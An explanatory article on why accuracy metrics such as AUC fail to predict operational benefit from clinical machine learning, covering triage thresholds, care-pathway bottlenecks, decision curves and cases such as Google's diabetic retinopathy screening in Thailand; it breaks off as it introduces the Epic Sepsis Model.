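# Accuracy metrics and operational success in clinical machine learning

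## What accuracy metrics count and what a clinic counts

Clinical machine learning uses software that has learned patterns from past patients' data to help care for new patients. A model might flag a suspicious scan, estimate a ward patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), outline organs before radiotherapy or draft a consultation note. Developers usually judge a model by accuracy metrics, which compare its output with a reference answer, case by case. Hospitals usually buy it for other benefits, such as shorter waits or less work for staff. Operational success means that the working clinic gets these benefits, and high accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

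### One thousand head scans

An emergency department sends 1,000 patients for a head CT scan. Each scan joins a worklist, the on-screen queue from which a radiologist picks the next scan to read. A few of the scans show bleeding inside the skull, which can need treatment within hours. The hospital therefore installs a triage model that analyses each new scan and moves the ones it flags to the front.

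Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients have a bleed, a prevalence of 5%. The model flags 45 of them (the true positives) and misses the other 5 (the false negatives). Of the 950 patients without a bleed, it flags 95 (the false positives) and does not flag the other 855 (the true negatives). These four counts form the confusion matrix, and the common accuracy metrics are ratios calculated from them.

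Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, here only 45 of 140, or 32%, so a radiologist who opens a flagged scan will find no bleed about two times in three. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, is 90%, but it is nearly worthless here because a program that never flagged anything would reach 95%.

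The low predictive value comes from the prevalence. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a study of emergency brain CT, 235 of 375 patients had a bleed, or 62.7%. Give the same model 1,000 patients from that group and it would produce about 564 true positives and 37 false positives, a positive predictive value of 94%. Its sensitivity and specificity would still be 90%, but its flags would almost always be right, and a radiologist would learn to treat them quite differently. (Real models do not hold even those two figures constant from place to place. One evaluation in the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* for brain bleeds found performance at its lowest in outpatients.)

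### The curve and the area under it

Most models do not produce a yes or a no. They give each scan a score, and someone chooses a threshold above which a score becomes a flag. The threshold in use, with the sensitivity and specificity it gives, is the operating point. Here is the same model at three thresholds, with invented but plausible figures for the strict and the loose one:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bleeds flagged | Bleeds missed | False positives | Total flags | Positive predictive value |
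|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 98% | 35 | 15 | 19 | 54 | 65% |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| Loose | 98% | 70% | 49 | 1 | 285 | 334 | 15% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. The false positive rate is the share of healthy cases flagged, which equals 1 minus specificity. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the model flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where it flags everything. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for a model that cannot distinguish the two groups and 1 for a model that separates them perfectly. Connecting the three points in the table to each other and to the two corners with straight lines gives an area of 0.952.

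The AUC can also be understood without a graph, as the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with a bleed a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this interpretation to radiologists in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* and showed that an older rank test, the Wilcoxon statistic, estimates the same quantity. The queue contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.952 means the model ranks about 45,220 of them in the right order.

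### What the area leaves out

An AUC does not specify a threshold. All three rows of the table describe the same model, with an AUC of 0.952, but it flags 54 scans at one threshold and 334 at another. A model with a lower AUC can even be the better choice for a particular clinic. Suppose a second model has an AUC of 0.915. At a false positive rate of 2%, it finds 40 of the 50 bleeds, while the first model finds 35. At 10% it finds 43 and the first model finds 45, and at 30% it finds 45 and the first model finds 49. A department whose radiologists will tolerate only about 20 false alarms per 1,000 scans should prefer the second model. The AUC doesn't show this because it equals the average sensitivity over all false positive rates, as the review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains, and that average includes rates at which no department would run the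 model.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a surgeon who relied on the new probabilities would advise a woman at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation.

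The AUC also does not reflect prevalence, since it compares diseased with healthy cases pair by pair, regardless of how many there are of each. Some researchers conclude that it misleads when a disease is rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, because the AUC measures how well a model separates two groups at any prevalence, and they list it among the measures that every evaluation should report. But they deny that any AUC, however high, is enough to call a model "useful". *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) recognises no use of the ROC curve that "coherently informs clinical decisions". Both hold that the right threshold depends on how much a wrong decision would harm the patient, which the curve does not show, and Van Calster and colleagues also find that plotting the curve adds little. They disagree about whether a pure measure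 of ranking still belongs in the evaluation, and it probably does for someone comparing two early versions of a model.

Accuracy metrics don't reflect when a score arrives or whether anyone acts on it, because the calculation uses only each scan's score and final diagnosis. A score that reaches the worklist after the radiologist has signed the report counts in full, and so does a correct flag that nobody looks at.

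### Three clocks on the same queue

A clinic measures delays in minutes, and the length of a delay depends on when timing starts. For example, in a hospital that does not yet have a model, a patient with a bleed might finish a scan at 14:00, and the images might reach the worklist at 14:05. If a radiologist opens them at 14:50 and signs the report at 15:00, the report takes 60 minutes from the end of the scan but 10 minutes from when the radiologist opens the images.

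Suppose a test is done at 14:00, the case enters a queue at 14:05, a person first opens it at 14:50, and the report is signed at 15:00. Waiting time, from entering the queue to first being opened, is 45 minutes. Turnaround time, from the test to the signed report, is an hour. Completion time runs from the start of a task to a usable result, including any checking and correction. Here it covers only the reading, which takes 10 minutes.

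With the triage model added, the flag appears at 14:17 if the model takes 12 minutes, close to the 11.9 minutes the AI system took on average to interpret a scan in the emergency brain CT study above. A radiologist who opens the scan at once and reads at the usual speed signs the report at 14:27. Waiting time falls from 45 minutes to 12 and turnaround time from 60 to 27, while completion time stays at 10. A tool that drafted the report might instead shorten the reading by a few minutes without reducing this patient's 45 minutes in the queue.

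Whether reading time or total turnaround time matters more depends on where the delay occurs. *Decoding collaboration obstacles* reports a small survey in which 12 of 21 neuroradiologists said they report a CT in under ten minutes, while 45 of 55 clinicians who wait for those reports said a CT report takes between one and 24 hours. Both figures are people's own estimates, but the gap is too wide for errors of memory to explain, so most of the delay lies outside the reading.

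Studies do not always distinguish interpretation time from turnaround time. The emergency brain CT study compared the AI system's 11.9 minutes with a mean "interpretation time" of 70.9 minutes for radiologists. Given the survey's ten minutes, 70.9 minutes looks much more like turnaround time, including the queue, than the time spent reading one scan. If so, the 59-minute difference does not measure how much faster the software reads, and a hospital would not save 59 minutes per patient by installing it, because a radiologist must still open the scan and sign the report. A Swedish study, *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System*, defined its endpoints more clearly. It followed 2,306 head scans, of which the software flagged 288, and measured the time from the end of the scan to the radiologist's first report. This is close to turnaround time, though the first report may not be the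 final one.

Official definitions of reporting time also vary. NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times*, guidance in force since August 2023, measures from the examination until a verified report is available to the clinician who requested it, and allows less than four hours for CT in emergency patients. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025), prefers the term "time to report", measures from the end of image acquisition, and warns that a finished report has not necessarily been read and acted on. The most misleading term is "waiting time", which in NHS diagnostic statistics means the time from referral to the test. This excludes the wait for the report, as the Royal College of Radiologists has complained.

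Even a well-defined time measure can be too coarse. When NHS England issued its guidance, the national imaging dataset recorded reporting times in whole days, with anything under a day entered as zero. A triage model could have cut the patient's turnaround from 60 minutes to 27, and the dataset would not have shown the improvement. NHS England planned a revised dataset that records times in minutes, but a hospital needs timestamps from its own systems to know whether a model saves time in emergencies.

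### Where accuracy and operational success separate

An accurate model can fail to improve care at four points between its score and the patient's treatment. First, the same model, with the same AUC, can flag a handful of cases or more than staff can review, depending on the threshold. Second, a correct flag saves only the time the scan would have waited in the queue, so even a very accurate model saves almost no time in a department without a backlog. Third, somebody has to check each flag or draft, and corrections can take as much time as the model saved. Fourth, a faster report helps only if the next scan, bed or surgeon is also available sooner, which is why the LungIMPACT trial of AI-prioritised chest X-rays followed patients as far as their CT scan.

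Studies of accuracy do not measure clinical impact. Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto and Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan, who both build clinical AI, made that complaint in a short *Nature Medicine* commentary in April 2026, *Is AI actually improving healthcare?* According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they argue that most of the literature tests algorithms on retrospective or tightly controlled data, where they tend to do well, and that research funding may reward novelty and performance metrics over careful study of clinical impact. An emergency physician's blog post, *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?*, summarizes the problem as the field measuring what is easy to measure. Wiens has also noted, according to ICT&Health's *AI in healthcare* (2026), that studies often ask whether clinicians find a tool helpful but not whether patients benefit.

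According to the physician's summary, the commentary also cautions that when outcomes improve after a hospital introduces a model, the model may not be the cause, because staffing, training and workflow often change in the same months. In one study from the systematic review of brain-bleed tools, the average stay of patients with a brain bleed fell from 10.92 days to 9.62 after a hospital adopted AI triage of its radiology worklist. Hospitals care about length of stay, and no AUC could have predicted this change. But the study compared one period with another at a single centre, so it cannot show how much of the 1.3-day drop was due to the software. Goldenberg and Wiens ask for randomised and prospective studies, outcomes that matter to patients, and monitoring after a model goes live.

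Two audits from later in 2026 measured how often the complaint applies. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) examined 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and blood tests. None had evaluated its model prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrived. About 22% had assessed whether acting on the predictions at a given threshold would do more good than harm, all using old data. More than 80% nevertheless claimed that the model was potentially useful in the clinic or would improve care. These claims were about as common among studies that had done neither kind of evaluation.

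Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial. They found the registrations through links in the agency's own summaries, a method likely to miss trials that began after a device was cleared or that were registered outside the United States, so the true number is probably higher. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate. In 3, it was an outcome that patients would notice, such as survival or the ability to function. The other 3 used a process measure such as workflow efficiency, a category that includes waiting time and turnaround time.

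## Map the care pathway and choose the measure of success

A care pathway is the ordered series of steps from a patient's test to the treatment or decision that follows. A clinical model usually speeds up one of those steps. How much that helps the patient depends on how long the other steps take and whether the staff who do them have room for more work. A hospital can find out both before it buys anything:

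1. List every step from the test to the treatment.
2. Time-stamp the start and end of each step for a few hundred recent patients.
3. Record who does each step and how many patients a week they can take.
4. Find the step that limits the whole pathway.
5. Choose the measure of success.

A team that starts at the bottom of this list tends to pick a measure the software is bound to improve, such as reporting time when the software drafts reports.

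### Drawing the map

Mapping the pathway requires watching the work, because written protocols often leave out the patient who misses an appointment, the blurred image and the scan that arrives overnight. Watching can also change what the hospital wants to buy. In *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI*, Zając (2024) observed and interviewed staff who work with chest X-rays in Denmark and Kenya. The study drew up five possible uses for AI there, including detecting emergencies, sending each examination to a reader with the right expertise, and checking finished reports against the images for missed findings.

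Two timestamps, taken when a case is ready for a step and when the step ends, give the step's length. A third, taken when somebody begins work, separates waiting time from working time.

The map should record who will respond to the model's output and what they will stop doing in exchange. In his lecture *Why Health AI Implementations Fail*, Singh, a hospital system's chief health AI officer, blames failures partly on extra workload, scarce resources and giving the output to the wrong people. In one of his examples, nurses assess every patient's risk of falling, and managers hope AI will reduce the work. It can do so only if the hospital lets nurses skip the patients the model rates as low-risk. Otherwise, they do the same assessments and also have a new score to read.

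### A pathway of 47 days

Suppose a hospital investigates possible lung cancer by giving the patient a chest X-ray, which a radiologist reports. If the radiologist suspects cancer, the patient has a CT scan, then an appointment at the lung clinic, then treatment. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Who acts | Average days | Days saved by halving it | Patients per week | Places per week |
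|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray report | Radiologists | 2 | 1 | 500 | 550 |
| CT scan | CT radiographers | 15 | 7.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Clinic | Lung physicians | 10 | 5 | 20 | 22 |
| Treatment | Surgeons, oncologists | 20 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The whole pathway takes 47 days. Software that halved the reporting time would save 1 day, about 2%, and reporting every X-ray instantly would save 2 days. Cutting the wait for treatment by a tenth would also save 2 days, and halving the wait for CT would save 7.5 days.

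The CT scanner is the limiting step. It has no spare places, so it sets how many patients can move on each week. Treatment has the longest wait, at 20 days, but it may not be the step to work on. The surgeons and oncologists have a spare place most weeks, so some of that wait is probably not a queue. The patient may be waiting for biopsy results or deciding between treatments.

Time saved before the limiting step can also be lost in the queue for it. If every X-ray report arrives a day earlier, every patient joins the CT queue a day earlier, but in the same order and for the same slots, so each scan happens on the same date as before. The wait for CT grows from 15 days to 16, and the pathway still takes 47 days.

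A model that is too ready to flag can make things worse. Two extra false positives a week, with no extra slots, would add 20 patients to the CT queue in ten weeks, and the wait would grow by about 3.5 days. Two extra CT slots a week would instead shorten the wait by about 4 days over the same period. They would send roughly one more patient a week to the clinic, which has room. (These sums ignore week-to-week variation, which matters a great deal for a service this full. The section on triage models deals with it.)

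### Choosing what to measure

The primary measure is the one result by which the hospital will judge the project. It should be the time between two events that matter to patients, and the limiting step should fall between them. In the example, the primary measure could be the time from X-ray to CT scan, with the time from X-ray to treatment as a secondary measure.

Outcomes later in the care pathway matter more to patients, but small effects on them are harder to detect. Suppose the time from X-ray to treatment has a standard deviation of 20 days. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* at the 5% significance level, a common rule of thumb calls for 16*s*²/*d*² patients in each of two groups, where *s* is the standard deviation. To detect a saving of 1 day, the hospital would need 16 × 400 / 1 = 6,400 patients per group. If 8 patients start treatment each week, filling both groups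 would take about 31 years. Detecting a saving of 10 days would need only 64 patients per group, which would take 16 weeks.

The hospital would learn very little about its patients by measuring reporting time instead, even though the effect of drafting software would show up there within days. If the pathway measure could never detect the benefit, that is usually a reason to reconsider the project.

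The measure should also count comparable patients in both groups, which published figures do not always do. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In a US trial among young people, 16 of the 25 whom the software referred went to an eye specialist (64%), against 18 of 83 under usual care (22%). But usual care referred everyone, while the software referred only those with a suspicious result, who had a much better reason to go. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports another measure from the same trial: the share of patients who completed an eye examination of any kind, which was 100% with the software and 22% without. This is stronger evidence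 for the software, though neither measure is the share of all patients with retinopathy who reached a specialist.

A safety measure tracks the harm that the change could plausibly do. For a model that flags X-rays, the obvious choice is the delay for patients with cancer whose X-rays the model does not flag. The hospital should set a limit before it starts, for example that no more than a stated number of these patients wait longer than they would have under the old system. If it sets the limit afterwards, it will be under pressure to accept whatever happened.

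The third measure covers patients the model is not meant to help. Moving some patients up a queue makes others wait longer because it adds no scanner slots. If 10 of the 40 weekly CT patients wait 3 days instead of 15, the other 30 wait 19 days on average, because the mean over all 40 stays at 15. That may be a good trade if the 10 are much sicker, but a hospital that measures only flagged patients will see their 12-day improvement and miss the 4-day increase for the others. The scanner's other users, such as patients with a different suspected cancer, belong in this measure too.

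### When a mean or a median misleads

Waiting times usually include a few very long ones. Suppose ten patients start treatment after 20, 22, 24, 25, 26, 28, 30, 31, 34 and 160 days, the last perhaps because they spent four months abroad. The mean wait is 40 days and the median is 27. If the longest wait in the next group is 35 days and the other nine are the same, the mean falls to 27.5 days while the median stays at 27. Judged by the mean, software installed between the two groups would seem to have saved 12.5 days per patient.

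The median is misleading when a change affects fewer than half of the patients. Suppose an eye-screening model gives 79 of 100 patients an answer in ten minutes but rejects the photographs of the other 21, who then wait 30 days for a specialist. The median wait is ten minutes, but the mean is more than six days. The head CT triage model described earlier flags 140 scans in 1,000, so it would also barely change the median over all scans.

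Means are the right choice for the map because the means of the steps add up to the mean of the whole pathway, and medians generally don't. Reporting the median together with the 90th percentile (the wait that one patient in ten exceeds) is safer for judging results.

Neither average includes patients who never arrive, so a clinic could shorten its average wait by losing the patients who were hardest to book. Measuring the share of patients who complete a step within a fixed time avoids this, because patients who never arrive count as failures. Researchers in Tanzania used such a measure in a trial of AI-supported eye screening with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among those with retinopathy serious enough for referral, 35.9% attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening, according to *AI screening helps more people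 with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), an announcement by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

### Simulating the pathway before buying the model

In *Designing Clinically Useful AI*, Parsa, Keyes and colleagues at Stanford (2026) turn this kind of mapping into a calculation. They propose that a hospital write a "target product profile" for a clinical model, an idea from drug and diagnostic test development. The profile specifies how well the model and the service around it must perform to do any good in that hospital. It is based on the workflow with and without the model, the capacity of each step, and the utility of each outcome, meaning how much a correct early diagnosis helps and how much a wrong classification harms.

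Their example is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that doctors often fail to diagnose. Several models can detect it from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with an AUC above 0.95. But confirming the diagnosis requires imaging and specialist cardiologists, and many health systems are short of both.

Parsa and colleagues simulated Stanford Health Care's pathway. A family doctor or the model flags a patient, who then needs an appointment at a triage service and, if the disease is still suspected, another at a specialist clinic. Each has a fixed number of appointments per week, and patients who can't get one stay undiagnosed. The simulation assigns a yearly risk of death from the disease of about 5% to undiagnosed patients and 0.5% to patients under treatment. It compares deaths under AI screening with deaths under the existing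 system, for sensitivities from about 0.5 to 0.975 and specificities from about 0.8 to 0.99.

At Stanford's actual capacity, only models with a specificity of about 0.925 or more reduced deaths in the simulation. Less specific models filled the appointments with healthy people, and in part of the simulated range there were more deaths than without AI. With 50% more capacity, a specificity of 0.85 was enough to reduce deaths.

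A rough calculation shows why specificity matters so much here. If 1 person in 500 has the disease and the hospital screens 10,000 people with a model of 90% sensitivity, the model flags 18 of the 20 who have the disease. It also flags about 750 healthy people at a specificity of 0.925, or about 1,500 at 0.85. The 18 patients have to compete with these healthy people for triage appointments. Any patients who don't get one would still count as true positives in an accuracy study, but their risk of dying would be the same as if the model had missed them.

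Hospitals can respond by adding appointments or by using several screens in sequence. Parsa and colleagues suggest an ECG model followed by a heart ultrasound and perhaps triage with the help of a language model. Two screens in sequence, each with a specificity of 0.85 and a sensitivity of 0.95, have a combined specificity of 0.98 and a combined sensitivity of 0.90 if their errors are independent. The errors of real screens tend to overlap, so the gain in specificity would be smaller.

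The simulation also compared two invented models. The one with an AUC of 0.95 could reduce deaths at many thresholds, while the one with an AUC of 0.85 could not reduce them at any threshold. Accuracy still matters here, but how much a hospital needs depends on its appointments.

The result is a prediction for one well-resourced Californian health system. The assumed 5% death rate affects how many lives the programme would save, but it should hardly change the break-even specificity, which depends mainly on how many true patients reach the clinic. A bigger omission is that the simulation counts only the appointments that false positives take up, not the worry and cost of an unnecessary referral. Parsa and colleagues note that other profiles would need different limits, such as colonoscopy places for bowel cancer screening, or intensive care beds, nurses and clinicians' willingness to respond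 for a model that predicts deterioration on a ward.

### Diabetic eye screening in Thailand

Google's retinopathy system in Thailand is a well-known example of an accurate model used in a care pathway that was not prepared for it. The health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year but had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

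*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the care pathway before the model was introduced. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and assessed the images themselves, and an ophthalmologist, usually working elsewhere, decided on referral. Nurses typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and received answers one to two weeks later. Some sent suspicious images by instant message and usually got a reply within days. The process could take up to ten weeks, whereas the model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

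The model seemed ready because *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) had reported specialist-level accuracy on 25,326 images from the Thai national programme. All of those images were gradable (clear enough to assess), so the test gave little evidence of how the system would handle poor photographs from a clinic.

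Google tested the system in 11 clinics over eight months, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Nurses there photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The developers had designed the model to reject images below a certain quality, and it rejected more than a fifth. Staff told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses thought some of these referrals were unnecessary because they could see no disease in the photographs. They also lost time retaking or editing images, and slow internet connections delayed uploads in several clinics. One nurse said her clinic had managed only 10 patients in the first two hours.

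When the images were good and the connection worked, the system removed weeks of waiting. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and the lead researcher, Emma Beede, called her "unstoppable" with the tool. But rejected images added to the load on specialists, who were already scarce, and uploads slowed a part of the pathway that had not been the problem. Accuracy measured on gradable images captures neither effect. Beede and colleagues relied on observation and interviews with nurses, so their study shows how the pathway broke down but not whether the system sped up or delayed treatment overall.

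*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a prospective study of the system's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand, from December 2018 to March 2020. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the model had a sensitivity of 91.4%, against 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its readings, and nearly the same specificity (95.4% against 95.5%).

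But the programme referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, ungradable images or poor vision. If Thailand met its 60% target and referred at that rate, about 850,000 people a year would need a specialist's examination, or about 17 new patients per working day for each of 200 retinal specialists. The estimate is crude, because general ophthalmologists could see many of these patients and some would never attend, but it suggests that the bottleneck would move from grading to examination and treatment.

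Yuan and Lee (2022) raised the same concern in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the study. They called the gains in efficiency and attendance "implied but unproven" and warned that specialist care might not be available for the extra patients.

Later evidence on attendance is mostly encouraging. Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies from four countries and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral after AI-assisted screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The effect varied widely between studies, and most of them also made other changes, such as adding reminders. A randomised trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of speed: 51.5% of patients attended when they got the result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they got it three to five days later.

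The Thai study in that review, published in 2025, used Google's system in alternate weeks and sent patients text reminders. Attendance was 89.1% with the system. The review gives the comparison figure as 70.9% in one place and 77.3% in another, and the difference from 77.3% could easily be due to chance. The review also lists 58.3% of the study's images as ungradable, compared with about a fifth in the earlier clinics, where ungradable images caused problems. Staff did not dilate patients' pupils for the first three months, which may partly explain the higher rate.

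The system is nevertheless spreading. It has screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. In Thailand, Google (2025) announced a partnership with the company Perceptra to support about 1 million free screenings over ten years. That is about 100,000 a year, compared with the 2.7 million a year needed to meet the ministry's target. A count of screenings also includes patients whose photographs the model rejects and patients who never reach a specialist.

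## Set the alert threshold by what the clinic can handle

A hospital that has mapped its care pathway knows how many extra cases a day the staff at each step can take. It should set the model's alert threshold largely by that number. Many hospitals instead keep the vendor's default, or pick the point on the ROC curve where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. Neither choice accounts for how many staff are on duty.

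### From a curve to a day's work

To turn a point on the ROC curve into a workload, a clinic needs only the number of diseased and healthy cases it sees in a day:

Flags per day = sensitivity × diseased cases + false positive rate × healthy cases

The first term is the number of true cases among the flags.

In a hypothetical example, a clinic receives 200 scans a day, 10 of them diseased, has staff to act on 20 flags, and is choosing between two models. Model A's ROC curve passes through (0.074, 0.60) and (0.15, 0.98), where the first number is the false positive rate and the second is the true positive rate. Model B's passes through (0.063, 0.80) and (0.5, 0.92). If straight lines connect each model's points to each other and to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), A has an AUC of about 0.92 and B has an AUC of about 0.88.

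| Model and threshold | Flags per day | True cases among them | Cases missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 20 | 6 | 4 | 30% |
| A, loose | 38 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 26% |
| B, strict | 20 | 8 | 2 | 40% |
| B, loose | 104 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 9% |

With 20 flags a day, A finds 6 cases and B finds 8, so this clinic should buy B even though its AUC is lower. The two curves cross at a false positive rate of about 0.12, where each model produces about 30 flags a day. A clinic with staff for 40 flags a day should buy A, which would find 9.8 cases, compared with 8.3 for B.

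Suppose the clinic buys A anyway and runs it at the loose threshold, hoping to catch nearly every diseased patient. Staff receive 38 flags and have time for 20. If they review them in order of arrival, they reach about 5 of the diseased patients, fewer than the strict threshold would have found, even though the model's sensitivity is 98%. Reviewing the highest-scoring patients first would bring the number back to 6.

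Twenty flags a day is also only an average. If each scan has an independent one-in-ten chance of a flag, the clinic will get more than 20 flags on over 40% of days. To stay within 20 on 95% of days, it would need a threshold that averages about 14 flags a day, at which B finds 5 or 6 cases and A about 4. Otherwise some flags will wait, and how long depends on the queue.

To set the threshold, a hospital can run the model on a few thousand recent local scans without showing anyone the output, sort the scores, and find the score that the top 10% exceed. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a similar method for deciding which AI outputs can skip clinician review. It ranks local cases by a reliability score and fixes the threshold at the last case within the chosen share, so the decision about a new patient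 does not depend on who else is in the queue. The threshold is used only if at least 95% of the accepted cases are correct. If neither of two successive methods achieves this, clinicians review everything. On one of the test sets, no configuration reached 95%.

### The same threshold when the disease is rarer

The positive predictive value follows from the same quantities:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

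Here is model B at its strict threshold, still with 200 scans a day, at four levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence | Diseased scans per day | Flags per day | True cases among them | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 42 | 32 | 76% |
| 5% | 10 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 1% | 2 | 14 | 1.6 | 11% |
| 0.2% | 0.4 | 13 | 0.3 | 2.5% |

The number of false positives rises only from about 10 a day in the top row to 13 in the bottom one, because most of the scans are healthy in every row. As prevalence falls from 5% to 0.2%, the workload falls by about a third while the true cases fall by 96%. In the bottom row, a radiologist opens 13 flagged scans a day and finds a diseased one roughly every three days. A hospital that extends a tool from its emergency department to its outpatient clinics can move down this table without changing any settings.

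### Weighing a false positive against a missed case

Capacity puts a ceiling on the number of flags, but some clinics have room for more flags than are worth acting on. Vickers and Elkin addressed this in 2006 with decision curve analysis, which scores a model by the good and harm that come from acting on it. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the calculation in terms of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. In counts, it is:

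Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n cases, and *p* is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which the clinician would act. A clinician whose threshold is 5% accepts 19 false positives for each true positive, so each false positive counts as 1/19 of a true positive. At 50%, the two count equally.

Multiplying net benefit by the 200 daily scans gives the number of true cases flagged per day, minus a deduction for false positives. With *p* at 5%, model A at its loose threshold scores 9.8 − 28.5/19 = 8.3. Model B at its strict threshold scores 8 − 12/19 = 7.4. Flagging every scan scores 10 − 190/19 = 0, the same as flagging none. If staff were unlimited, the clinic should prefer A.

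People disagree about *p*, since a patient who dreads surgery may want a higher value than a patient who dreads cancer. A decision curve therefore plots net benefit over a range of reasonable values of *p* and compares the model with two simple policies, acting on everyone and acting on no one. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows when the model beats each policy. It beats acting on no one when its positive predictive value is higher than *p*, because net benefit is positive exactly when TP/FP exceeds p/(1 − p). It beats acting on everyone when the share of diseased cases among the unflagged is lower than *p*. At model B's strict threshold, 40% of flagged scans and 1.1% of unflagged scans (2 of 180) are diseased, so that operating point is better than either simple policy for any *p* between 1.1% and 40%.

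In a full decision curve, *p* is also the cut-off applied to the model's predicted probabilities, so a model loses net benefit if those probabilities are wrong, however well it ranks patients. In a prostate cancer example from *Decision curve analysis*, one model had an AUC of 0.67 and its rival 0.61, but the first model's probabilities were somewhat off. Ranking and calibration favoured different models, and neither measure alone was enough to choose between them. Net benefit combines the two, and *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting it with a decision curve.

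Researchers often don't set the alert threshold by what the clinic can handle. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* found that few studies of machine learning for cardiac surgery use decision curves. In one large comparison that did use them, the gain over the established risk score was modest.

### Net benefit with twenty places a day

The ordinary net benefit formula assumes that somebody acts on every flag. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) drop that assumption in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*. They define realised net benefit as the benefit a hospital can achieve with its actual resources, and they distinguish two kinds of limit on those resources. An absolute limit is a fixed number of places, such as three free intensive care beds. A hospital can exceed a relative limit by giving something up, as when it converts surgical beds for very high-risk patients.

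The clinic can handle at most 20 flags a day, so Model A can no longer use its loose threshold. At the strict threshold, its net benefit is 6 − 14/19 = 5.3 true cases a day, a drop of more than a third. Model B already fits within the limit, so its net benefit stays at 7.4. The limit therefore makes B the better choice instead of A.

If the clinic can call in a radiologist for overtime, but thinks this worthwhile only for scans with at least a 15% chance of disease, each extra false positive cancels out 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, of a true positive. Moving A from its strict to its loose threshold adds 3.8 diseased scans and 14.4 healthy ones, for a net gain of 3.8 − 14.4 × 0.176, or about 1.25. A's total rises to about 6.5, still below B's. Overtime would not help B, because only 1.4% of its next group of scans are diseased. A overtakes B only if the clinic would pay for overtime to read scans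 with a chance of disease of about 10% or less.

Singh and colleagues point out that a hospital can do this calculation before the model guides anyone's care. It needs a rough figure for *p*, which clinicians may find hard to give. As in the overtime example, the hospital can instead find the value at which the decision changes and ask clinicians whether their figure would be above or below it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

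The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of an alert that staff could not use well. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which comes from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records.

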